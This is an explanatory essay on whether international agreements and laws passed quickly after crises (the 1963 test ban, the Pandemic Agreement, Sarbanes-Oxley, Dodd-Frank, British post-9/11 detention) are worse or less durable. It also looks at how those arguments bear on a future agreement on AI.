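# Quality and durability of agreements made in haste after crises

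## What counts as a hasty agreement, and how to judge one

After a war scare, a financial crash, a pandemic or an industrial accident, governments often conclude agreements and pass laws that they had put off for years. A post-crisis agreement is an international commitment or a law whose adoption a recent shock caused or sped up. Some observers expect such agreements to be worse than slower ones, with gaps and terms that nobody can check. Others reply that without the shock there would have been no agreement. This disagreement also applies to artificial intelligence, because a serious accident with an AI system could push governments into an international agreement within weeks.

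American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and initialed a treaty ten days later. The World Health Assembly, the decision-making body of the World Health Organization (WHO), opened talks on a pandemic treaty on 1 December 2021 with its decision *The World Together* (2021). Its members adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Eighteen months later no country could sign it because they had still not finished an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments that come from them, according to *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), an agency report published by Boursorama.

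Elapsed time is a poor guide to whether an agreement was hasty. By that measure, the first agreement looks hasty and the second does not. The State Department's history of the test ban, *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, counts eight years of earlier efforts and credits them with narrowing the disagreements before negotiators reached Moscow. ADST (2016), an oral-history archive of American diplomats, likewise attributes the short talks to nearly a decade of deliberation.

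### Time, preparation and pressure

People tend to conflate three things when they call an agreement hasty. The first is drafting time, which runs from the crisis to the agreed text and is hard to measure because it depends on which event counts as the crisis. For the Moscow talks on the nuclear test ban treaty, the State Department gives 10 days, the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives 12, and ADST gives 21 because it includes the days up to the signing ceremony. These figures leave out the time between the crisis and the talks. If the count starts from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war, the drafting time was nine months. If it starts from the American hydrogen bomb test of March 1954, whose fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the drafting time was more than nine years, and the treaty can hardly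 be called hasty. The drafting time for the Pandemic Agreement was just over five years, counting from the WHO's declaration of an emergency in January 2020. Negotiators finalised the main text on 16 April 2025 after 13 formal rounds, according to IISD (2025), a news service on international negotiations.

Preparation is the work that governments, officials and outside experts did before the crisis, such as holding earlier rounds of talks, carrying out technical studies and trying out positions on the other side. It sometimes includes an off-the-shelf proposal, which is a measure drafted before the crisis, often for another purpose, that governments adopt because it is ready. The 1963 ban on all nuclear tests except underground ones was close to that, since Western governments had long favoured it.

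Another factor is pressure to agree, meaning the damage governments expect, at home or abroad, if they leave without a text. It rises after a shock and then fades. In *What Makes International Agreements Work*, a study for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, O'Brien and Gowan (2012) describe this pattern in the G20, the forum of large economies whose leaders began meeting during the 2008 financial crisis. They argue that the leaders could decide rapidly while they shared a sense of an urgent common problem, and that cooperation waned when that sense went. A deadline is not the same as pressure. Negotiators were due to bring the pandemic annex to the Assembly in May 2026, but they missed the date and all member states backed an extension (Health Policy Watch, *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*). By the autumn, some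 delegations were telling Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, that they saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

The three can vary separately. Ten days may be enough for a question that diplomats have rehearsed for eight years, while a new question may need more than two years. A hasty agreement is one whose parties finalized the text under pressure and did less work than the problem needed, counting work from both before and after the crisis. People will judge differently how much work a problem needs.

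### Legal form, and the cases

Agreements also differ in what they oblige the parties to do, and when. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that a treaty is a written agreement under international law by which states or international organisations intend to create legal rights and duties, whatever its title. A political commitment is a written agreement that creates no such rights or duties. This is close to the definition provisionally adopted in 2026 by a drafting committee of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, and set out by the committee's chair in *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026). Ratification is the formal act by which a state that has signed a treaty accepts its obligations. Before that, signature only commits the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select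 Depositary Terms*. Entry into force is when the treaty starts to bind the states that have accepted it, often after a set number have done so.

An agreed text can take a short or very long time to become binding. The test ban took eleven weeks, including almost three weeks of debate on the floor of the US Senate. According to WHO, the Pandemic Agreement will enter into force 30 days after 60 countries have ratified it. Countries cannot start ratifying it until the Assembly adopts the annex.

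Six post-crisis texts, from arms control, nuclear safety, finance, health and domestic security, give a range of speeds and legal forms:

| Crisis | Text and date | Earlier preparation | Legal form | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 25 July 1963 | Talks from May 1955 | Treaty | In force since 10 October 1963 |
| Chernobyl reactor accident, 26 April 1986 | Conventions on early notification and on assistance, 26 September 1986 | International guidelines, 1984 and 1985 | Treaties | In force since October 1986 and February 1987 |
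| North Korea's notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 12 March 1993 | US–North Korea Agreed Framework, 21 October 1994 | North–South Korean declaration on denuclearisation, 1992 | Political commitment | Broke down in 2002–2003 |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act, 26 October 2001 | Anti-terrorism proposals, 1995–1996 | US law | In force, except provisions that lapsed in March 2020 |
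| Failure of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | G20 declarations, 15 November 2008 and 2 April 2009 | Financial Stability Forum report, April 2008 | Political commitments | No end date |
| COVID-19, from January 2020 | WHO Pandemic Agreement, 16 April 2025 | International Health Regulations, 2005 | Treaty, not yet open for signature | Annex due May 2027 |

### Five tests of quality

Quality here means how well an agreement's text is designed for its purpose, and five tests capture most of it: coverage, precision, verification, response to breach and means of change.

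Coverage is how much of the problem an agreement addresses. A gap is a harmful activity that the agreement leaves unregulated, whether deliberately, as with underground testing in 1963, or by oversight. Gaps do more damage where people can shift the regulated activity into a form or place outside the agreement (displacement). Coverage also depends on how much the agreement requires. O'Brien and Gowan distinguish an agreement's breadth (how many issues it includes) from its depth (how much it requires of states), and they find that broad agreements are often shallow. The core UN human rights treaties cover a wide range of issues and appear to change little in the hardest cases. An agreement that names every relevant activity but requires only what governments already do in effect still has a gap.

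A text is precise if its parties, even reading it in bad faith, would find it hard to disagree about what it forbids. The test ban does well by this standard. It prohibits "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapons tests, because without further controls nobody could have told a peaceful explosion from a military one. The drafters noticed and closed that loophole in a ten-day negotiation. The pandemic negotiators had far more time, but in September 2026 they were still working out what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", including whether to leave out influenza viruses. They had chosen deferral, which means adopting a text while leaving a disputed part to later negotiation. Unlike vague wording, deferral at least makes clear what is missing.

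Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping its commitments. It can involve inspections, instruments, compulsory reporting or outside review; the G20, for instance, assigned the International Monetary Fund to assess its members' finances. Verification depends less on drafting skill than on what governments can detect and what they will let foreigners see. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted a limited nuclear test ban in July 1963 partly because it avoided the contentious issue of inspections, according to the Arms Control Association. Another year of negotiations would not by itself have made hidden explosions detectable.

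Some agreements directly penalize parties that cheat, but O'Brien and Gowan find that bad publicity and a damaged reputation are more common sanctions. They also warn that strong enforcement is not necessarily an improvement, because states that expect punishment may sign only a shallow agreement, or none. A demanding agreement with weak enforcement can sometimes achieve more. The five tests can therefore conflict, and it would be a mistake to judge an agreement by counting how many it passes.

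The last test is whether the parties can change the text when they learn more. Unless a treaty provides otherwise, amending it requires every party's consent. Some texts have a sunset clause, which ends them on a set date unless they are renewed. A review clause only requires the parties to re-examine the text at a set time. Thompson, who studied the climate negotiations, distinguishes two kinds of flexibility in *Rational design in motion* (2010). When all the parties are uncertain about the same facts, they need transformative flexibility, which is a way to alter the agreement itself. States that fear trouble of their own need adaptive flexibility, which is a way to depart from the rules for a while, such as an escape clause, while the agreement stands. The weeks after a shock usually bring the first kind of uncertainty, since nobody yet knows quite what went wrong. If Thompson's reasoning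 holds, agreements made in haste need a working amendment procedure more than agreements made slowly do.

### Durability is a separate matter

Durability is how long the parties keep to an agreement, and it is a poor guide to quality. The test ban has lasted more than sixty years, and it cut radioactive fallout, which was much of its purpose. But the State Department, in a passage quoted by the Nuclear Museum, concedes that the treaty had little practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons, though it set a precedent for later arms control. The treaty may have lasted partly because it let the nuclear powers go on testing underground. It is also hard to amend, since any change needs the approval of all three original parties. The United States used that rule at a 1991 conference to resist turning the treaty into a complete ban.

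A well-designed agreement can also fail to keep the parties that matter most. Thompson finds that the flexibility in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, is consistent with states responding sensibly to uncertainty, but the United States never ratified it. O'Brien and Gowan use that failure to show how domestic politics can undo an agreement, and they argue that even a well-designed one will fail without political support won in advance. An agreement's collapse is therefore weak evidence that it was badly drafted until one knows why the parties left.

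### Compared with what?

To blame haste for a bad agreement, one would want to compare it with a slower agreement on a similar problem that turned out better. The test ban and the Pandemic Agreement are too different for this comparison. Three governments negotiated the test ban, which had a single activity to restrict, while the Pandemic Agreement involves the WHO's whole membership and has to organise a system of laboratories, databases and drug makers. O'Brien and Gowan also allow for difficulty, arguing that a small effect on a hard problem may be as great a success as a large effect on an easy one. Their study leaves out agreements meant to prevent change, which they think are especially common in security, so it applies to arms control only with some care. Governments also do not choose their speed at random. They finish quickly when they already agree, which makes haste look good,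 or when they drop whatever they disagree about, which makes it look bad.

A flaw in a hasty agreement is not proof that haste caused it. Thompson objects that much of the work in his field observes a condition and a feature of the resulting agreement, then infers that one produced the other without examining the bargaining. When he examined it, he found that the inference held for the Kyoto Protocol but not for later additions to the climate regime's flexibility, which owed more to bargaining power and to states' concern for their own share of the costs and gains. A gap in a post-crisis agreement may have the same causes. The most useful evidence is the record of the talks, which can show whether negotiators noticed the gap, whether they discussed ways to close it, and whether they ran out of time or met a refusal.

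The other comparison is with no agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that a sound agreement is worth 100, a flawed hasty one 40, and none zero. Leaving aside any harm done in the meantime, rejecting the hasty agreement is better only if the chance of getting the sound one later is above 40 per cent. If the hasty agreement has a one in five chance of growing into the sound one, accepting it is worth 40 plus a fifth of the remaining 60, or 52, and the threshold rises to 52 per cent. The threshold falls if the hasty agreement would do active harm or lead governments to think the problem is solved. Most disagreements about haste are really about these chances, which nobody can work out from a treaty's text.

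Finally, the cases that come to mind are a biased sample. An agreement that collapses in public attracts hearings, memoirs and books. The two Chernobyl conventions, which governments adopted five months after the accident, are much less famous. A list of notorious failures will therefore include many hasty agreements without showing how often hasty agreements fail. Cases that produced no agreement are missing altogether. Forgetting the crises after which governments agreed nothing makes crises look more productive than they are, and forgetting the slow negotiations that never produced a text makes slow negotiation look more successful than it is.

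## The view that haste produces bad agreements

Roberta Romano, a professor at Yale Law School who studies financial regulation, makes the fullest case against acting in the heat of a crisis. She writes about American statutes, which need no foreign government's consent, but much of her reasoning would carry over to treaties. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (2014), she describes what she calls an iron law: Congress passes major financial legislation because of a crisis, when it knows little about what has happened, and adopts ready-made solutions that often suit the problem badly. Mistakes are inevitable because financial markets keep changing, and American checks and balances make those mistakes very hard to undo. Each crisis adds another layer of rules, and Romano thinks the accumulated rules work less and less well.

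Other scholars share her view. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), a law review article that challenges this view, describes a prominent group who believe that voters' temporary outrage pushes lawmakers to pass ill-conceived "bubble laws".

### From panic to a law that nobody can repeal

The argument starts from legislators' desire to be re-elected. A financial crisis brings daily media coverage and demands for action, and a politician can explain "doing something" to anxious voters more easily than waiting. So legislators act quickly even though they know they cannot tell which policy would be best. Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, says that waiting until experts agreed on the causes would improve the decision, but that legislators will find it impossible to wait. Legislators who act without knowing the causes can find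 the right remedy only by luck.

Legislators also need a measure they can enact quickly. Romano draws on the political scientist John Kingdon, who described how "policy entrepreneurs" promote a favourite measure for years and then offer it as the solution when a shock makes the public receptive. These entrepreneurs have the off-the-shelf proposals that Congress wants, but Romano objects that they designed them for quite different problems, some of them imaginary.

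Congress can also order government agencies to write the detailed rules. This can be reasonable, because agencies have experts and writing rules takes years, by which time the facts may be clearer. Romano doubts that Congress delegates for this reason, because it sets deadlines that leave agencies no time to learn anything. She finds it more plausible that legislators delegate to protect themselves, since they can take credit if the rules work and blame the agency if they don't.

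Once a hasty law is passed, it is hard to repeal or change. A repeal has to get through the same committees, chambers and presidential signature as the original bill, and legislators would rather use their limited time on new matters. Even the regulated firms may lose interest in repeal once they have paid to comply, since the expense keeps smaller rivals out. Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, called regulation "a bit of a moat" around the bank's business. Congress took decades to repeal the separation of commercial and investment banking it had imposed in 1933, and eleven years to make fairly small changes to a 1977 law on foreign bribery.

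The argument depends mostly on this last step. If Congress could correct its mistakes within a year or two, legislating in haste would do little harm, which is why Romano wants crisis laws to have expiry dates.

One of Romano's own examples complicates the case against haste. She criticises the Basel accords, the international agreements on how much capital banks must hold, alongside two American statutes. Regulators spent about five years on the second accord and published it in 2004, with no financial crisis pressing them. It let banks use their internal risk ratings to calculate how much capital they needed, and Romano calls the result an "utter failure" in the crisis of 2007–2009. She blames the speed at which markets change, which leaves any regulator behind. She also thinks that the political manoeuvring needed for an international consensus makes it hard to weigh risks, according to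 The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation*. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has much to do with haste.

### Ready-made rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after an accounting scandal, and the telecoms company WorldCom followed in July 2002. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act nine days later. It required companies to have independent audit committees, restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients, and made companies certify their internal controls, the checks that keep their accounts accurate. Campaigners had advocated all three measures for some time. According to Romano, the research available to Congress gave little reason to think the measures would improve companies' performance or reduce audit failures, and later research gave even less.

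The internal-control rule became the most disputed part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Managers have to assess their company's controls every year, and an outside auditor has to attest to the assessment. A 2005 survey of 217 mostly large companies by Financial Executives International, an association of finance directors, put the average first-year cost at $4.36 million per company. Congress took eight years to exempt any companies from the auditor's part of the rule, and it exempted only the smallest, in the Dodd-Frank Act, which was also passed after a crisis.

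These facts show that the rule was expensive and slow to change, but they are weaker evidence about its benefits. Romano points out that the Act's governance rules apparently made no difference to how well financial institutions withstood the 2007–2009 crisis, but Congress had written them to prevent accounting fraud, and a bank with honest accounts can still fail in a run. It is also unclear whether more time would have helped. If the campaigners' proposals were poor, Congress could have adopted them just as easily after two years of hearings. Haste would have done harm by leading legislators to skip research that might have dissuaded them, but it is hard to know whether they would have listened to it.

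### The Dodd-Frank Act

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, the main American legislation on the financial crisis, is 848 pages long. Sarbanes-Oxley has 66 pages, the Banking Act of 1933 has 37 and the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 has 31. Romano uses page counts as a rough measure of complexity, and by that measure Dodd-Frank is far more complex than the other three. But Congress wrote the 1933 law in the depths of the Great Depression, so a crisis does not always produce a long statute.

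Much of the Dodd-Frank Act consists of instructions to agencies. A 2011 count found 400 required rules and 87 studies, and a later count found 398 rules. Agencies had missed 104 deadlines by the law's first anniversary. In *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, Romano reports that after four years all 280 of the Act's deadlines had passed and agencies had missed 45 per cent of them. They had finished 52 per cent of the required rules and had not yet proposed 24 per cent.

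These figures, which critics often quote as proof of bad drafting, establish only that the rules were delayed. Delay hurts firms, which cannot plan around rules that do not exist, but it can also mean that regulators are taking care. On Romano's own theory, crisis laws go wrong because legislators decide before they understand, and an agency that finishes a rule four years later at least has a chance to avoid that. Extra time may achieve little by itself, however, as one of her examples shows. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, had worked for well over a decade on a rule to help shareholders nominate company directors, but a federal court struck it down in 2011 because the Commission had not properly analysed the rule's costs and benefits.

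Romano's criticisms of the Act's content are more serious. It did not deal directly with runs on "shadow banks", which are firms that lend like banks without being regulated as banks. It also left out Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that guaranteed huge numbers of mortgages. Both had contributed to the crisis. The Act did require firms that package risky mortgages into securities to keep 5 per cent of them, on the theory that the firms had been careless because they passed all the risk to others. Romano replies that many had kept large amounts of these securities, and that the losses helped to bring them down. The Act also required companies outside finance to report on minerals from conflict zones, though even supporters of this rule did not claim that it had anything to do with the crash. Industry estimated the cost of the rule at $9 billion to $16 billion.

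If Romano is right, these are failures of coverage, and they matter more than the page count. But she attributes them more to politics than to speed. In her account, legislators traded unrelated provisions for votes, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had given generously to election campaigns. Barney Frank, who led the bill through the House of Representatives, thought an official inquiry into the causes of the crisis would be a "distraction", and agreed to one only once he had made sure it would report after the law passed. Romano is a fierce opponent of the Act, and Frank would have described his motives differently. But even by her account, he had settled on his explanation of the crash and did not want to wait for another. Congress passed the Act 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed, which was enough time to investigate if its leaders had wanted to.

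### What happens when one counts the words

Romano (2024) later tested part of the iron law statistically in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, published in the American Law and Economics Review. She started with a list of important banking laws compiled by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the agency that insures American bank deposits. She kept the 25 that dealt specifically with banking, passed between 1927 and 2010. She called a law crisis-driven if Congress passed it during one of three banking crises (1929–33, 1984–91 and 2007–10) or in the two years afterwards. Ten laws met that definition.

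The crisis laws cluster in time more than chance would explain, while the other fifteen show no pattern. On average, Congress passed about one important banking law every two years during and just after crises, and one every four years otherwise.

She then counted words. "Shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required" stood for restrictions, and terms such as "if", "except" and "unless" stood for complexity, an idea borrowed from software engineers, who measure how complicated a program is by how many decisions it contains. The results were:

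| Average per law | Crisis-driven laws (10) | Other laws (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive words | 1,220 | 339 |
| Conditional words | 612 | 218 |

Both differences are statistically significant, although the first group has only ten laws, so one very large law like Dodd-Frank can raise its average considerably. Romano found the same tendency in the regulations that agencies then wrote. Depending on the measure, these grew 2.5 to 6.7 times as fast in the year or two after a crisis law as after an ordinary one.

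She acknowledges the weak points. Some of the results for regulations lose their significance when measured by the number of words added instead of the growth rate, or the reverse, and she has no explanation for this. The crises also differ. The savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, a wave of failures among mortgage lenders, led to more laws than the other two together, yet restrictive words in banking regulations grew by only 2.4 per cent a year, against 11 or 12 per cent in the others. From 1961 to 1976, with no banking crisis and only one important banking law, restrictive words grew by about 10 per cent a year.

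The larger limitation is that counting words such as "shall" and "unless" does not measure a law's quality. Romano accepts that the iron law does not imply that more regulation, or more complex regulation, is bad policy. The test also leaves out Sarbanes-Oxley, her main example of legislative failure, because that Act covers all kinds of business. The test is good evidence that crises produce heavier regulation, but her claim that they produce worse laws still rests on the case studies.

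Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, asked instead whether Congress passes major financial laws only when there is a crisis. They measured each law's importance by citations, much as a search engine ranks web pages by the links to them. The crisis explanation fitted securities laws, which govern the sale of shares and bonds, very well, but it fitted banking laws far less well. They concluded that crises alone cannot fully explain what is wrong with American bank regulation.

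Romano considers Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge's list of laws unsuitable for testing her theory. She prefers the deposit insurer's list, which was compiled with hindsight and covers only banking. But 15 of the 25 laws on that list date from calmer years, which brings her closer to their position and means that crises cannot be blamed for the faults in much of American banking law. In 2014 she wrote that the enactment of major financial laws was "invariably crisis driven". Ten years later she claimed, more narrowly, that Congress always responds to a financial crisis and that its responses are heavier than its ordinary laws. The narrower claim is consistent with Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge's findings.

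### Detention without trial in Britain

Part 4 of Britain's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act is a clearer example of a bad provision passed quickly. The government introduced the bill on 12 November 2001, two months after the attacks on New York and Washington, and it became law on 14 December. It had 129 sections, some on matters such as bribery abroad that had little to do with the emergency. Part 4 let the Home Secretary detain foreign nationals indefinitely without trial if he suspected them of international terrorism and could not deport them. Often he could not, because the European Court of Human Rights had ruled in 1996 that a state may not send people to a country where they face a real risk of torture. To make the detentions possible, Britain suspended part of its commitment to the right to liberty under the European Convention on Human Rights.

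On 16 December 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by eight to one in *A and others v Secretary of State for the Home Department* that the power was incompatible with the Convention. Most of the judges in the majority thought the power made little sense, as well as being harsh. It did not apply to British suspects, although the government accepted that some of them were dangerous too, and it left foreign suspects free to go to any country that would take them, where they could carry on plotting. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading judgment, traced the problem to the government's use of an immigration measure to deal with a security threat. This is very close to Romano's complaint about off-the-shelf proposals, because ministers had extended a power they already understood to a problem it did not fit.

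In this case an independent body examined the text and found a specific fault in its design, which is better evidence than a page count. It is still uncertain whether haste caused the fault. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had raised doubts about the power while the bill was going through, so ministers had heard the objection, and they then defended the power in court for three years. If they had simply made a slip under pressure, they would probably have corrected it sooner. The month-long timetable may have mattered more because it made it difficult for Parliament to insist on changes. The fault also did not last as long as Romano's theory would predict. In March 2005 Parliament replaced detention with control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts and could apply to British citizens as well.

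### The case against signing anything on AI

Some American writers argue that an international agreement on AI would do more harm than having none. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, advised against binding limits before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels instead, because earlier treaties failed in two ways. Japan left the naval treaty system in 1934, after the other powers had spent years planning their fleets around its limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but secretly built an enormous weapons programme. R Street thinks an AI treaty would be open to both withdrawal and cheating, since nobody can measure a model's capability by counting its parameters (the numbers it learns in training) and a research programme that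 obeys a treaty would look the same as one that breaks it.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make a harsher version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence research institute. They argue that limits would bind only the side that obeys them. American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. China would also gain from slowing everyone down, because it is behind in the most advanced models and chips. They say verification is almost impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and inspectors would have nothing to count. They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the part of the article containing this passage, and that the ideas in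 that part came out of a conversation with the model.

The argument has force wherever cheating is easy to hide and one side's legal system is much stricter than the other's. The historical examples support it less than they seem to. Japan announced its departure, so better verification would have changed nothing. The United States had given up biological weapons on its own in 1969, before the convention existed, so the treaty did not end a programme it would otherwise have kept. Governments also negotiated that convention over about three years without a crisis to hurry them, and it still had no means of checking compliance.

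Dodge and Hochberg propose instead that the United States deny China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. This proposal is also hard to reconcile with their claim that computing power cannot be inspected or capped, because export controls depend on knowing where the chips go. They admit that the present controls leak, and cite three men charged in Singapore over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. If the United States can track chips well enough to withhold them, it could use some of the same information to check compliance with a treaty. They could fairly answer that export controls still slow the buyer down when some chips get through, while a treaty that one country evades restrains only the country that complies.

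None of this is really an objection to haste. R Street comes closest, warning that finance officials, sent to talks that need engineers, might agree to binding commitments because they look like achievements at a summit. Romano's legislators face the same temptation because they must be seen to do something, but she believes that waiting for better information would improve a law. If Dodge and Hochberg are right that China would cheat and nobody could catch it, spending ten years on a treaty instead of ten days would not make it less dangerous.

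## The view that a crisis is the only chance to act

John Coffee of Columbia Law School, a critic of Romano, accepts much of her history but draws the opposite conclusion. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee 2012) starts from the common observation that Congress seems to reform the securities markets only after a crash. Coffee thinks this is because a crash gives ordinary investors a rare chance to beat the financial industry in Congress. Once the crisis has passed, the industry wins back much of what it lost. If he is right, the main danger after a crisis is that Congress will do too little and act too late.

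*Regulating After Crises* (Blackman, 2011) quotes Coffee calling Romano and her allies the "Tea Party Caucus" of law professors, after the American movement against big government. Coffee writes that their theory "comes very close to asserting that democracy is bad for corporate efficiency". He also disputes Romano's claim that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act broke with a federal tradition of only requiring companies to disclose information. He points out that Congress had already regulated companies' conduct in a 1935 law that broke up pyramids of utility companies and a 1940 law that required investment companies to have independent directors.

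### Why the public usually loses

Coffee's reasoning comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who asked why large groups so often fail to act in their own interest. Suppose a new rule would save 100 million people $10 a year each and cost ten banks $50 million a year each. The public would gain $1 billion, twice what the banks would lose. But few people would spend a week lobbying for $10, especially since people who do nothing would get it too. Each bank could spend several million dollars fighting the rule and still come out ahead, and ten banks can easily agree to share the work. Olson called the public in such a case a latent group, one whose members share an interest but each have too little reason to organise.

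After a crash, people have lost money and are paying attention. Coffee argues that it then becomes worthwhile for a "political entrepreneur", typically an ambitious politician, to organise them. Romano distrusts people who promote a favourite measure after a crisis, but Coffee thinks the public would have no effective champion without someone like them.

Even then, some problems have almost nobody to champion them. Coffee calls the prevention of systemic risk a "political orphan". Systemic risk is the danger that one firm's failure will bring down others and damage the whole economy. Pension funds and unions usually speak for investors against the industry, but Coffee notes that they may side with the industry on this issue, because reducing systemic risk can also reduce lending and employment.

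### After the panic

Coffee calls this cycle the Regulatory Sine Curve, after the wave that rises and falls regularly. Congress passes a strong law, agencies write ambiguous rules and enforce them half-heartedly, and eventually Congress weakens the law itself. By 2012, he reports, regulators had already considerably relaxed the Dodd-Frank Act's rules on executive pay. *Regulating in the Light* (2014), a law review article, describes financial firms that were still opaque even to their own executives and vulnerable to sudden runs four years after Congress passed the Act to end such problems.

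The missed deadlines that Romano counts against the Act therefore have two possible explanations. Congress may have asked for more rules than anyone could write in the time, or the industry may have slowed the agencies down. We can't tell which from the number of late rules. It would be more useful to know whether the late rules were weaker than those finished on time.

Later events gave Coffee's view some support. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which a bank automatically faced the Act's stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that crisis laws are almost impossible to undo. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023, and people still argue over whether the old rules would have saved it.

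Coffee is less convincing about mistakes. He admits reform laws often contain flaws, but says these usually disappear quickly in the second half of the cycle. But after Sarbanes-Oxley, small companies waited eight years for relief from the auditor's part of the internal-control rule, even though Michael Oxley, one of the law's two sponsors, had said he would have given them more flexibility if he had "another crack at it". Lobbying also tends to remove the provisions that cost powerful firms most, which are not necessarily the badly designed ones and may be the ones that work. A rule that large firms have already paid to comply with, and that burdens their smaller rivals, can survive even if it does little good. Romano and Coffee could therefore both be right about different parts of the same law.

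### Policy windows

John Kingdon, whose policy entrepreneurs appear in Romano's account, had a broader explanation of when governments act. He thought problems, proposals and politics develop more or less separately. Officials worry about a changing list of problems, specialists work on proposals whether or not anyone has asked for them, and elections and the public mood determine what politicians will support. A policy window is the short period when a pressing problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. It closes when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, when they try to act, fail and lose interest, or when another event takes over the news.

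A disaster can open a policy window by pushing a problem to the top of the agenda. Kingdon thought windows could also open without a disaster. A new government can open one, and some open on a schedule, such as when a budget or an expiring programme comes up for renewal.

Kingdon focused mostly on attention, while Coffee focuses on power. If politicians simply have too much else to do, anything that makes them look at a problem might be enough. If a rich and well-organised industry is blocking them, they probably also need an angry public, which a scheduled review will not create.

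### Washington and Moscow in 1963

Chris McGuire, who worked on American arms control with Russia and later on AI policy towards China, applies the crisis argument to diplomacy. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says that US–Soviet nuclear negotiations produced "zero substantive results" before the Cuban missile crisis. The two countries concluded the Hotline Agreement and the test ban within nine months of the crisis. McGuire thinks it gave leaders and negotiators on both sides a visceral sense of responsibility for preventing a catastrophe, and that Chinese leaders have never had an experience that would give them the same sense.

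The Hotline Agreement addressed the slow communication that the crisis had exposed. Messages between the two leaders had taken so long to arrive that Khrushchev had his decision to withdraw the missiles read out on Moscow radio. The United States proposed a direct link in December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted the following April, and their representatives signed a short memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963. It provided for a telegraph line through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each government promised to keep the link working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The line, which carried text and not speech, opened on 30 August. The two countries' leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. Their governments agreed to add satellite links in 1971, and the hotline remained in place after the Soviet Union dissolved.

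The hotline agreement was signed only eight months after the crisis, and it is hard to find a serious flaw in it. It was also unusually easy to get right. The text covered one small thing in detail, including the cable route. Neither side needed inspectors, because each could send a test message and check for a reply. Neither had anything to gain from cheating, and no industry stood to lose money. The hotline is good evidence that a hasty agreement can last, but it is weak evidence that a crisis can push through an agreement that powerful people oppose. In *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, Lee, a law professor in Seoul, makes a similarly modest claim about the AI hotline that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026, suggesting that emergency safeguards may be the minimum on which rival governments can agree.

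McGuire's figure of zero is also slightly too low. In December 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Antarctic Treaty with ten other countries. It banned nuclear explosions on the continent and let the parties inspect one another's bases. The two powers gave up little, since neither wanted to test weapons there. The missile crisis may have been necessary for the test ban, but the years of talks before it were also useful.

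### The argument applied to AI

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British institute Chatham House, argues in detail that AI needs a shock of this kind. According to the paper, the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' model weights (parameters). The paper argues that better summits and clearer principles would change neither position, but a crisis might, because it would force quick decisions, weaken vetoes and make the harm of doing nothing obvious.

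That seems more plausible for the American obstacle than for the Chinese one. A disaster could persuade Washington that national rules were not enough, but it would not make inspections any less intrusive. If each government suspected the other of causing the disaster, both might become more secretive. Wilkinson and colleagues claim only that crises frequently produce governance of some kind, and say that they "have not reliably produced good governance".

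Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, is blunter in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance: "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis." He points out that the League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations the Second. He also connects the International Atomic Energy Agency with Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo on chemical weapons with the trenches. Technology companies, he observes, increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose any specific proposal, as Coffee would expect of an organised interest.

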